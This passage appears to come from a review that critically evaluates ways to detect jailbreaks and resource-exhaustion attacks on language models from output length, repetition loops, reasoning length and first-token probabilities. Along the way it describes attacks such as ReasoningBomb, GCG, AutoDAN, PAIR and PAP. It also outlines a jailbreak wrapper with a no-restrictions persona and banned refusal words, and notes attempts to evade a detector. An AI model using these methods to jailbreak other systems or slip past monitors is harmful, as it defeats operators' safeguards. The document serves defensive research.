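Liu and colleagues designed ReasoningBomb partly to avoid repetition. They argue that simple checks can flag gibberish prompts and highly repetitive outputs, so a practical attack should produce reasoning that looks like work on a hard problem. They train a model to write the questions and reward it for the length of reasoning each question is likely to cause. A small predictor estimates this length, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for every long answer to finish.

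Tests of the attack covered seven open models and three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). The attack produced an average of 18,759 output tokens across the ten models, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries and 35% more than the next-best attack. Detectors that examined the output missed 98.7% of the attacks, and a combined check of input and output missed 98.4%.

A repetition alarm would presumably miss most of these attacks too. A length alarm would have a better chance of catching them, but the six- to sevenfold difference is between averages, so the operator would need to know how often hard but legitimate questions produce 19,000 tokens before choosing a threshold. Limiting each account's total use might work better than an alarm on single replies, since an attacker has to send many such questions to do much damage.

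Liu and colleagues also simulated the effect on a shared service with a cap of 32,000 tokens per response. When one request in ten was an attack, the attacks took up 64.3% of the computing time and the service handled roughly half as many ordinary requests. An attack request must therefore have taken about 16 times as long as an ordinary one. This ratio is well above the average difference in tokens, so the simulation may describe an unusually bad case. Gu and colleagues note that the damage to a real service also depends on its caps, its spare capacity and how it handles late replies.

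### Stopping a loop

Zhang and colleagues compared four defences on three models that accept images and text: InstructBLIP 7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA 7B. To cause loops, they used altered images, LoopLLM, and GCG, which tunes a string of tokens at the end of a prompt. They tested eight combinations of model and attack. The loop rates all come in steps of four percentage points, which suggests about 25 samples per combination.

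One defence, truncation, stops the output at a lower maximum length. Another, n-gram blocking, forbids any token that would complete an n-gram the model has already written. The other two, AUSteer and TRC, change the model's internal activity. AUSteer adjusts individual components that seem linked to repetition. TRC weakens 5% of the components of the residual stream at one early layer by about 73%.

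The table gives simple averages over the eight combinations. The final column is accuracy on two sets of 200 ordinary questions about images.

| Defence | Outputs that looped | Mean output length | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 2,693 tokens | 80.5% |
| Truncation | 84% | 618 tokens | 80.5% |
| Blocking repeated n-grams | 1.5% | 26 tokens | 80.25% |
| AUSteer | 48% | 1,865 tokens | 68.25% |
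| TRC | 28.5% | 864 tokens | 80% |

AUSteer is almost certainly the method that lost about 12 percentage points. In a separate test on one of the question sets, the answers averaged about two tokens. Truncation would not affect answers that short, and they would contain hardly any repeated n-grams to block. Zhang and colleagues report 81.5% for TRC on that set, half a point below the unmodified model, so AUSteer is the only method left. Most of its loss was on questions about text in images, where accuracy fell from 79% to 60.5%.

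AUSteer was also unreliable against the attacks. It reduced InstructBLIP's loop rate under GCG from 96% to 4%, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B's loop rate under LoopLLM rose from 32% to 84%, and its average output grew to the full 4,096 tokens.

Blocking repeated n-grams looks clearly better than the other defences, but the accuracy test could hardly have revealed its main drawback, because two-token answers contain almost nothing to block. If the defence forbids repeated runs of three tokens, a model writing the earlier list of zeros can produce a zero, a comma, a zero and another comma, but not the third zero, which would repeat the run "zero, comma, zero". The same rule could damage program code, tables and contracts, where phrases often have to recur word for word. A fair test would need long outputs of this kind.

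Truncation barely changed the loop rate, since a truncated loop still counts as a loop. But it cut the average output by more than three quarters, which is what matters if the concern is cost. It also cuts off long answers that people want, and an accuracy test with two-token answers can't measure this either.

TRC reduced the loop rate from 85.5% to 28.5%, a relative reduction of about two thirds. The "57% on average" in the paper's summary is the same reduction in percentage points. TRC worked best against altered images, reducing the loop rate on Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 100% to zero. Under GCG, 60% of that model's outputs still looped, and under LoopLLM the rate fell only from 32% to 28%.

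Zhang and colleagues also tried TRC on text-only models. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the time spent generating replies to attacks by 91% to 99.6%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by −2 to +1 percentage points across five models, including three reasoning models. Customers of a commercial API can't add TRC themselves.

A further experiment suggests that the components TRC selects help cause the loops. The researchers took attack prompts that always led to a loop and replaced the activity of these components with values from the same request without the attack. This removed the loop in 80% of cases, compared with 40% when they replaced an equal number of random components. Adding the attack's activity to normal requests did not produce loops, so these components seem to contribute to a loop but not to be enough to start one.

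Some of these defences would also remove the signal used for monitoring. If the server blocks repeated n-grams, an attack that would have caused a loop may produce a short, odd reply and stop normally. The operator saves computing time but loses the evidence that someone was trying to waste it, whereas truncation leaves the loop in the log.

### Does any of this apply to jailbreaks?

The loop rates in these experiments can't serve as detection rates, even for resource-exhaustion attacks. Zhang and colleagues kept an attack sample only if it made the target model repeat a cycle of one or two tokens at least ten times in a row. Their average of 85.5% therefore covers only attacks they already knew could cause loops. Given this selection, the 32% for LoopLLM on Qwen2.5-VL-3B is surprisingly low. An operator would also receive failed attempts, which a loop alarm would miss.

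Loops in these experiments may have little to do with jailbreaks. Researchers first used GCG to find strings that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues used it instead to find strings that make a model repeat itself. When the target is a harmful answer, nothing in the search favours a loop. A loop would usually hinder the attacker, because a model stuck on one phrase isn't giving instructions.

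Jailbreak prompts could still cause loops or long outputs by accident, especially if they contain strange text. Manu and colleagues' benchmark provides weak evidence for this. Short strings of random words produced outputs at least as long as the context window in 14% to 16% of trials on the three models, compared with 4% to 5% for ordinary instructions. But unlike most jailbreak prompts, those strings contained no request, and the models may have rambled because they had nothing to answer.

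None of these studies measured how often jailbreaks for harmful content produce loops. To measure this, researchers would have to collect jailbreak prompts without regard to whether they cause repetition and run them on the same model as a sample of ordinary requests. They would then have to calculate separate loop rates for successful jailbreaks, refused attempts and ordinary answers, including answers to requests for repetition. Without those rates, an operator can't estimate the recall or precision of a loop alarm for jailbreaks.

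## Response length as a sign that a jailbreak succeeded

Response length could reveal a successful jailbreak even when the output contains no repetition loops. A refusal can be a single sentence, but an answer to a request for dangerous instructions has to include the instructions. If the difference in length were large and consistent, an operator could find successful jailbreaks by counting tokens alone.

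The most detailed test of this idea is *VerbosityGuard*, a draft workshop paper by Failure-First, a project that runs jailbreak prompts on language models and collects the results. The project published the draft on its own website, and some of the labels came from small language models. There seems to be no peer-reviewed test of the same detector, so nearly all the evidence on response length comes from one project's data.

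### The VerbosityGuard figures

Failure-First analysed 1,751 responses from 51 models to jailbreak prompts, counting 798 as compliant and 953 as refusals. Compliant responses averaged 1,356 tokens and refusals 857. Using length to distinguish them gave an AUC of 0.651 (95% confidence interval 0.626 to 0.677), meaning that a randomly chosen compliant response was longer than a randomly chosen refusal about two-thirds of the time. The main analysis excluded another 421 responses that complied only in part, which averaged 941 tokens.

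By default, the proposed detector flags every response of 661 tokens or more, the threshold that gave the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 76% | 51% | 55% | 0.64 | 62% |
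| 661 tokens | 63% | 37% | 59% | 0.61 | 49% |
| 1,000 tokens | 47% | 24% | 62% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 1,500 tokens | 33% | 14% | 66% | 0.44 | 23% |

An F1 of 0.61 is slightly worse than the 0.63 a detector would score by flagging every response. Such a detector would catch all 798 successful jailbreaks and raise 953 false alarms, but false alarms lower F1 only modestly when nearly half the sample is successful jailbreaks. Only the 400-token threshold scores above 0.63, and barely. Failure-First also chose the default threshold and scored it on the same responses, which slightly inflates its F1.

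The results varied widely between providers. In the table below, Ollama is a program for running open models, and "meta-llama" and "meta" are presumably two labels for models from the same company.

| Provider label | Compliant responses | Refusals | Mean tokens, compliant | Mean tokens, refusal | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36 | 45 | 1,879 | 511 | 0.836 |
| Nvidia | 104 | 158 | 2,789 | 1,162 | 0.784 |
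| meta-llama | 106 | 131 | 464 | 270 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 43 | 94 | 633 | 559 | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek | 63 | 61 | 2,160 | 1,612 | 0.657 |
| Ollama | 360 | 226 | 1,132 | 1,002 | 0.613 |
| Liquid | 39 | 31 | 1,440 | 1,075 | 0.512 |
| Qwen | 17 | 23 | 1,470 | 1,077 | 0.482 |
| meta | 12 | 40 | 294 | 269 | 0.456 |

Failure-First calls the signal universal in direction because compliant responses were longer on average in all nine groups. But a few very long outputs can raise an average. For Qwen and "meta" the AUC is below 0.5, which means that a randomly chosen refusal was slightly more likely to be longer than a randomly chosen compliant response. These two groups have only 17 and 12 compliant responses, fewer than the draft's own minimum of 20, so their AUCs are compatible with a modest signal or with none.

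A single threshold makes little sense for such different models. The average refusal from DeepSeek's models is more than three times as long as the average compliant response from the meta-llama group. The best threshold ranged from 269 tokens for "meta" to 3,192 for DeepSeek. An operator who runs one model could avoid this problem by choosing a threshold for that model.

Some individual models gave much better results. The AUC was 0.887 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 0.879 for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B and 0.864 for Mistral Large. The samples are small, though. The draft says that each of the six models in this comparison had at least 20 responses of each kind, but this can't be true of both OpenAI models, which would need at least 40 compliant responses between them when the whole OpenAI group has only 36.

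An earlier check by Failure-First used 22 compliant responses and 30 refusals from gpt-oss-120b. At that sample size, an AUC of 0.887 has a plausible range of roughly 0.79 to 0.99. The signal on this model is probably real, but the exact figure is too uncertain to rely on.

A comparison of median response lengths on 12 models found that compliant responses were longer than refusals by a statistically significant margin on seven of them. On gpt-oss-120b, the median compliant response was about 31 times as long as the median refusal. On Devstral 24B, a model from Mistral, it was only half as long. Devstral tended to explain why a request was harmful when it refused, and it gave bare code or data when it complied. One other model also had shorter compliant responses, but neither reversal was statistically significant.

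Model size did not predict the ratio, which may not be stable even for a single model. For Llama 70B, it was 3.27 through a paid interface and 1.08 through a free one, though the prompts or length caps may have differed. Failure-First concluded from this check that length should not be used as a detector without calibrating it for each model. It also reported in a later draft that the signal reverses when the answer is compact structured text.

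### How the responses got their labels

The labels are probably the weakest part of the analysis. Failure-First used a language model's verdict if available and otherwise a keyword rule's. The grading model was either Claude Haiku 4.5 or a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is very small for judging whether an answer contains usable harmful content.

Failure-First reports a kappa of only 0.126 between the model grader and the keyword rule. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. The analysis therefore mixes two kinds of label that agreed little more than chance would predict. Failure-First says that its model grader agreed much better with human judgement, but gives no figure.

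Random labelling mistakes would mix the two groups and make length look less useful than it is, but mistakes that depend on length could make it look more useful. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an automatic screen that could make such mistakes. If a response matches two refusal patterns and two patterns typical of instructions, the screen counts it as a refusal at 119 words and as a non-refusal at 120. If a length detector were tested on these labels, part of its score would come from the labelling rule.

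Other rules could shift the result in the opposite direction. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a successful jailbreak only if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases. A long answer has more chances to include one of them by accident. *VerbosityGuard* does not give its keyword rule, so it's hard to guess whether its labels might favor long or short responses.

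The result also depends on which models are tested. Failure-First repeated the comparison on about 25,000 responses from 190 models, this time counting characters. Compliant responses were now much shorter than refusals, averaging 333 characters against 1,006. Many of them came from "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse. These models' answers were all about 217 characters long.

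Leaving those models out only raised the ratio of compliant to refusal length from 0.33 to 0.39. Failure-First attributes the remaining reversal to compressed versions of Qwen models that gave short outputs, and concludes that character counts are a poor substitute for token counts. The mix of models seems a likelier cause than the unit, since on any one model a response with more characters usually has more tokens too. The draft paper mentions only that the AUC for characters approaches 0.5 when such models are included, which understates the reversal, since refusals were about three times as long as compliant responses.

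### Refusals are often long

Length detection assumes that safety training teaches a model to give a short stock refusal, and that a model gives its usual long answers when it complies. An average refusal of 857 tokens, over 600 words, doesn't fit this assumption well. A minority of very long refusals probably raised the average, since refusals in the earlier check on 12 models had a median of 434 tokens and a mean of 927.

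Some of this length may have come from the model's reasoning rather than the visible answer. For models that reason before answering, Failure-First reports an AUC of 0.636 for the response alone and the same for the response and reasoning together. Adding about a thousand uninformative tokens to each count would normally lower the AUC. The two figures may match because the "response" counts already included the reasoning, as OpenAI's total does. An operator who copied the threshold would need to know which count it applies to.

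Newer models also tend to give fuller refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16 models' replies to 200 harmful requests. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, compared with 23% across all the models. About 70% of all refusals gave an ethical reason, and 39% offered a safer alternative, such as general information on the subject. The study examined wording, not length, but a refusal that includes a reason and an alternative must usually take more tokens than a one-sentence refusal. If this trend continues, length detectors will become less accurate unless replies to successful jailbreaks also get longer.

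Failure-First suggests that disclaimers and warnings make partly compliant responses longer. Its figures give little support for this, because partly compliant responses averaged 941 tokens, compared with 1,356 for fully compliant ones.

### The missing comparison with ordinary answers

Every false-positive rate in the analysis is the share of refusals that the detector flagged, which was 37% at a threshold of 661 tokens. An operator mainly needs to know how many ordinary answers the detector would flag, because they make up most traffic, but the sample contained none. Essays, computer programs and travel plans can easily run past 661 tokens.

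This gap is serious because the reasoning behind the detector implies that it would struggle to tell jailbroken answers from ordinary ones. If a jailbroken model goes back to its usual way of answering, its answer should be about as long as an ordinary answer to a request of similar complexity. Length would then show that the model had answered, but not whether it should have. The AUC against ordinary answers could be close to 0.5 even on gpt-oss-120b, where the AUC against refusals was 0.887.

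Three of the four small models in Manu and colleagues' benchmark averaged well over 661 tokens without an attack. A commercial assistant may well be briefer, but it isn't safe to assume that most harmless answers stay under that threshold.

Harmful answers might be longer than ordinary ones if jailbreak prompts tend to ask for detailed instructions while many users ask quick questions. A detector based on length would then partly measure the type of request, and it would flag harmless users who also wanted detailed instructions.

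### Would it save any checking?

Failure-First proposes sending long responses to a more expensive classifier, rather than blocking them, and letting most short ones through. For a service with a million responses a day, the draft claims that the 661-token threshold would cut classifier calls from a million to about 370,000.

This doesn't follow from the data. The detector flagged about 502 of the 798 compliant responses and 355 of the 953 refusals, or 857 of 1,751 responses (49%), so the classifier would have to process 490,000 responses out of a million. The 63% in the draft is the share of refusals below the threshold. Failure-First seems to have applied that percentage to all responses.

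The corrected saving of 51% applies only to a sample containing nothing but jailbreak attempts. Under the draft's assumption that more than 99% of requests to real services are harmless, the saving depends almost entirely on how many ordinary answers are shorter than 661 tokens. It would be about 70% if three in ten were longer and about 30% if seven in ten were. In both cases, the detector would miss 37% of successful jailbreaks if its recall stayed the same.

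If the operator had sent a random 49% of the sample to the classifier, it would have included about 391 successful jailbreaks. Selecting by length included 502, so the token count helped somewhat. But if ordinary answers have the same spread of lengths as jailbroken ones, the operator would have to check 63% of ordinary answers to catch 63% of the jailbreaks, which is no better than picking responses at random.

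Length is more useful when the operator already knows that a prompt is a jailbreak attempt, for example in a safety test or on an account under investigation. The operator then only needs to know whether the model refused, so refusals are the right comparison group. But searching for refusal phrases is also nearly free, and the 30-phrase judge described earlier labelled about 215,000 responses at no cost. Keywords also recognised refusals better than length did in the study of SENTRY.

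The draft's design runs a keyword search only on responses that the length filter has flagged, so the search would skip the 37% of successful jailbreaks that the filter lets through. Since both checks take milliseconds, an operator could run both on every response. The draft puts the AUC of keyword rules at 0.60 to 0.70 and that of a language-model classifier at 0.85 to 0.95, but Failure-First describes these figures as estimates and did not measure all three detectors on the same responses.

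Keyword searches also have problems. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2025) compared several automatic judges on 1,440 hand-labelled responses, and keyword matching had the lowest precision, at 60%. Yang attributes this to the reasoning text, in which a model may call a request illegal and then answer it anyway. About 80% of the harmful responses contained a listed refusal phrase. The list was crude, including "never" and "is not", so a more selective list applied only to the final answer should do better. It would also need updating as the wording of refusals changes. Li and colleagues found that apologies had appeared in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in 4% or fewer by early 2026.

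### Does the length of the reasoning help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they might use more reasoning tokens when they comply with a jailbreak than when they refuse. Failure-First tested this on 137 responses. The 72 compliant responses averaged 1,129 reasoning tokens and the 65 refusals averaged 1,110. Using the token count to tell them apart gave an AUC of 0.503, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

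With so few responses, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.60. The result is evidence against a strong signal on these models but can't exclude a weak one. It also contradicts the project's earlier claim that models reason much longer when they comply. The draft gives the old difference as 106%, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²¹, while the analysis behind it gives 75%. According to Failure-First, the earlier figures probably came from a different set of responses or a different grading method. If changing the responses or the grading can erase such a highly significant difference, the null result may not be very secure either.

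Yang found the opposite. He attacked open and commercial models with four kinds of jailbreak and plotted reasoning length against whether the answer was harmful. Harmful answers followed longer reasoning in all three groups of models: Qwen3, the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, and a set of commercial ones. His labels were better than Failure-First's because he counted an answer as harmful only if three language models all judged it harmful, a rule with nearly 100% precision on the hand-labelled responses. But he shows the relationship in scatter plots, without an AUC, and each group combines several models. If the models that reasoned longest were also the easiest to jailbreak, the plots could show a relationship that doesn't exist within any one model.

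In a pilot test in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), one model complied with 27%, then 51%, then 80% of harmful requests as its reasoning was made longer, but changing the reasoning-effort setting on another model produced no steady trend. This is evidence that long reasoning can weaken refusal, but it doesn't show that an operator can recognise a jailbreak by its reasoning length. The null result could hold for ordinary jailbreaks even if very long reasoning makes some models less safe. Earlier work cited in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that extra computation during reasoning can make models more robust to attack.

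Newer evidence contradicts the draft's explanation for its null result, which is that the model decides whether to comply only after it has finished reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The first token itself predicted this poorly, so the information was in the model's internal state and not in the text.

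Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning short at various points and had the model answer several times from each. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives more weight to the first few sentences of reasoning. It reports that on some prompts, two openings with similar meanings led to opposite decisions.

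An early decision would fit the null result, because the rest of the reasoning would have little effect on whether the model refuses. It would also fit Yang's result, because a model that has already decided to comply may use the remaining tokens to plan a detailed answer, while one that has decided to refuse has less to plan. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model and the request.

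Even if Yang's pattern holds up, the operator would again have to separate jailbreaks from harmless requests that need a lot of thought. Neither Yang nor Failure-First included harmless requests in the comparison.

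## Token probabilities in the first words of a reply

Token probabilities are available from the first token, so an operator could stop a harmful reply before the user reads any of it, whereas a detector based on length has to wait until the reply ends. Such an early signal is plausible because Ri and colleagues could usually predict from a model's internal state at its first token whether it would refuse. The text at that point is a single token, but the probabilities also show which other openings were likely.

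### Why an attack might change the opening

Stock refusals have predictable openings, such as "I cannot", and so do most answers to ordinary questions. Candogan and colleagues found that a harmless prompt usually left one or two likely candidates for the first token, while a successful attack left more. One explanation is that a jailbreak makes the model divide its probability between openings like "Sure, here is", which its training to follow instructions favours, and refusals, which its safety training favours.

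Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, tested the simplest detector of this kind, which flags a prompt when the most likely first token of the reply has a low probability. On Llama 2 7B, the detector had an AUC of 0.89 against AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and 0.92 against a set of handwritten jailbreaks.

On Vicuna, the signal reversed. The AUC against AutoDAN was 0.17 on the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.05 on the 13-billion-parameter version, so the attacks usually produced a more confident first token than harmless prompts did. Vicuna has weak safety training, so it may have had little tendency to refuse. AutoDAN also searches for prompts that make a chosen opening likely, which may have added to the effect.

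Chen and colleagues improved the detector in two ways. They put a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" before each prompt, which raised confidence more on harmless prompts than on attacks. They also divided the logits by a number called the temperature before calculating probabilities. In their example, one prompt gives three tokens the logits 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. The top token's probability is 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58. The order reverses because a higher temperature gives more weight to weaker alternatives, and the second prompt has two of them.

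With both changes, the AUC against AutoDAN on Vicuna 13B rose from 0.05 to 0.94. The result looks fragile because one sentence and one setting made such a large difference, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the instruction carefully can improve detection.

### Single-pass detection

Candogan and colleagues' method, single-pass detection (SPD), uses many more of the probabilities and learns from examples what an attack looks like:

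1. The model generates the first five tokens of its reply.
2. At each position, the software takes the 50 most likely tokens and records the negative logarithm of each one's probability, which gives 250 numbers.
3. A support vector machine, a standard program that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples, classifies the 250 numbers as an attack or not.
4. If it decides that the prompt is an attack, the operator withholds the reply.

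"Single-pass" means the method calls the model once per prompt. It took 0.23 to 0.36 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for SmoothLLM, which needs ten replies.

The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works) and PAP (which uses persuasion, such as flattery). The table shows the share of prompts that SPD flagged. For the three GPT models, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so SPD used those five over 25 positions.

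| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP | All attacks | Harmless: AlpacaEval | Harmless: QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 100% | – | – | 99.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 98% | – | 85% | – | 94% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 99% | 95.8% | 79.3% | 84% | 93.7% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 98% | – | – | 87.2% | 13% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 100% | – | – | 85% | 10% | 9% |
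| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3% | – | 71% | – | 91.2% | 16.5% | 10.8% |

The paper's headline result, a true-positive rate above 93% with a false-positive rate under 12%, is for Vicuna. Detecting attacks on Llama 2 was much easier. The GPT-4 result is based on only 40 attack prompts, and all these models are now old.

Candogan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 on Vicuna, but they calculated it from rates instead of counts, as if attacks and harmless prompts were equally common. Their test set had 875 attacks and 2,400 harmless prompts. Using those counts, F1 is about 0.83.

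When SPD had access to only the top five tokens of the distribution, its detection rate on Vicuna fell from 94% to 79% and its false-positive rate rose to 14%. It still caught every attack on Llama 2.

### SPD has to learn each kind of attack

On Vicuna, a detector trained on one attack often missed others, which suggests that jailbreaks don't all make the opening of a reply less certain in the same way. When Candogan and colleagues trained SPD on GCG prompts alone, it caught 98% of new GCG prompts but no AutoDAN prompts. When they trained it on AutoDAN alone, it caught 98.5% of new AutoDAN prompts but no GCG prompts. When they trained it on both GCG and PAIR, it caught only 2% of AutoDAN prompts.

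One possible reason is that AutoDAN and GCG shift the certainty of the first token in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues found that, on the same model, AutoDAN made the first token more certain than it was for harmless prompts. If GCG made it less certain than for harmless prompts, a classifier would need examples of both attacks.

SPD did generalise between related attacks. After training on PAIR alone, it caught 84% of PAP prompts, which, like PAIR's, are written by a language model. Candogan and colleagues point out that retraining the detector to include a new attack takes seconds. But someone first has to notice the attack and collect successful prompts, and until then the detector may miss it completely.

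SPD also flagged harmless prompts that were unlike its training data. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of a set of programming prompts. Adding 200 such prompts to the training data cut this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, it flagged only 0.2% without the added prompts. An operator of a model like Vicuna would need training examples of every common use, and new ones as those uses changed.

The researchers also tried to evade the detector by changing GCG to search for a harmful answer while keeping the output probabilities close to those for harmless prompts. On Llama 2, ordinary GCG usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps, but the modified version never succeeded in 500. This is good evidence that GCG can't easily hide the signal on Llama 2. However, SPD worked best on that model, and a person or a language model rewriting prompts might find a way to evade it that GCG can't.

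In another test, the researchers told Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless questions with "Sure, here is". The false-positive rate dropped from 11.8% to 0.5%, so SPD was not simply flagging that phrase. The drop also shows that one sentence about format can change the classifier's decision. SPD detects GCG and AutoDAN, which are already designed to produce the same opening, but the researchers did not test adding the instruction to other jailbreaks.

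### Do attacks raise or lower negative log-probabilities?

Candogan and colleagues, who developed the detector SPD, conclude that attacks shift negative log-probabilities to smaller values. Rubenbauer and colleagues, whose detector SENTRY scores the first ten tokens of a reply, report larger values and call this higher entropy. These findings can both be true because SPD records all 50 top-ranked candidates at each position, while SENTRY records only the token the model generated.

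Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and always picks the most likely one. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Harmless prompt | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely token | 98% | 40% |
| Probability of each of the other four | 0.5% | 15% |
| Negative log-probability of the chosen token | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Average negative log-probability of all five | 4.24 | 1.70 |
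| Entropy | 0.13 | 1.50 |

The attack spreads probability more evenly across the candidate tokens. The chosen token becomes less likely, which raises SENTRY's measure, and the other candidates become more likely, which lowers most of the numbers in SPD. Candogan and colleagues also found higher entropy at the first token after an attack.

Their mathematical explanation for the shift, which they offer only as intuition, is less convincing. They argue that an attack which trains towards a target word such as "Sure" lowers the logits of all other tokens, and that this reduces the negative log-probabilities. But lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lowering all except the target's makes the other tokens less likely, which raises their negative log-probabilities. A simpler possibility is that a search often stops once the attack works, when the harmful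 opening has just become more likely than the refusal and both are still likely.

### How SENTRY calculates its score

SENTRY needs no examples of attacks. It uses TokenSAR, a score that other researchers designed to detect false statements by language models. For a reply whose tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is

TokenSAR = Σᵢ wᵢ · (−ln pᵢ), where wᵢ = Rᵢ / Σⱼ Rⱼ

Rᵢ, the importance of token i, is 1 minus the absolute value of the similarity between the original sentence and the sentence without that token. A similarity of 1 means the two have the same meaning. SENTRY measures similarity by comparing the averages of the sentences' word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

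The following example uses four tokens instead of ten, with invented probabilities and importances.

| Token | Probability | −ln p | Importance R | Weight w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Here | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| code | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The score is 0.94, compared with 0.51 for a plain average of the four negative log-probabilities. Most of the score comes from the word "code". If the model had given that word a probability of 0.95, the score would have been 0.22. A harmless reply with an unexpected noun near the start can therefore score as high as a jailbroken one.

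Rubenbauer and colleagues ran 50 harmless, 50 plainly harmful and 50 jailbreak prompts on each model. Each score in the table is the mean of the middle half of the values. "Plain average" is the same detector without the importance weights, and Llama Guard is Meta's classifier for harmful content.

| Model | Harmless score | Jailbreak score | SENTRY precision | SENTRY recall | SENTRY F1 | Plain average F1 | Llama Guard F1 |
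|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
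| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.09 | – | – | – | – | – |

The importance weights helped on five of the seven models with results, made no difference on Llama 2 and hurt on Vicuna. In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, SENTRY's F1 was 0.77 to 0.82 on the four Llama models and Mistral, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3.

### A threshold that guarantees false alarms

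SENTRY sets its threshold at the 75th percentile of harmless scores, so it flags about a quarter of harmless prompts, which limits its precision even in the best case. If a model refused every plainly harmful request, and SENTRY caught all 50 jailbreaks and flagged none of the refusals, it would still flag about 12 or 13 harmless prompts, for a precision of 80%. If only 1% of requests were successful jailbreaks, precision could not exceed 4%.

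The threshold is also imprecise because it comes from 50 prompts. From sampling error alone, it could flag between about 14% and 38% of new harmless prompts of the same kind.

Rubenbauer and colleagues also tested SENTRY on XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, and report a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.7. They say the test shows that SENTRY doesn't make the model less helpful. Their description suggests that they tested only the harmless prompts. If so, the figures must refer to recognising harmless prompts. The precision was then certain to be perfect, because there were no attacks to mistake for harmless prompts, and the recall means that SENTRY wrongly flagged 30% of the prompts.

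A higher threshold would probably work much better on some models. On Llama 3.1, three quarters of the harmless prompts scored 0.24 or less and three quarters of the jailbreaks scored 1.00 or more, so a threshold of 0.5 would have caught most of the attacks with far fewer false alarms. Without an AUC or the full scores, it's hard to tell how much better SENTRY could do, or whether the same threshold would work for other attacks.

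### Fifty requests in one wrapper

The 50 jailbreak prompts for each model place different harmful requests inside nearly identical text. For most models, this text includes instructions to play a character with no restrictions, reply in "Cipher Code", and avoid apologies and words such as "cannot", "however" and "it". Bracketed colour names are scattered throughout the prompt. The Llama 2 prompts use a different combination, which includes corrupted characters and a villain persona. The 200 prompts in the larger test use the same surrounding text, so they add requests but no new kinds of attack.

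For the DeepSeek model's jailbreak replies, the 25th percentile, the 75th percentile and the mean of the middle half are all 0.81. The model probably began most of these replies with the same ten tokens. If so, the 50 prompts provide little more than one observation of its opening.

The experiment also doesn't include harmless requests in the same wrapper. A prompt that bans common words and asks for a cipher could make any opening less predictable, even if the request is for a cake recipe. SENTRY may therefore be detecting strange instructions instead of a conflict over safety. That could still be useful, since few ordinary users write such prompts, but we would have less reason to expect SENTRY to catch a jailbreak in plain, persuasive English.

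Ten tokens are also a small sample for judging whether an attack worked. Rubenbauer and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the opening contained no listed refusal phrase, but some models begin with the requested phrase, such as "I'm happy to help", and then refuse. On Llama 3 8B, the keyword search classed all 50 jailbreaks as successful, while a manual check of the same wrapper on 50 prompts found 47 successes.

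### Where the signal fails

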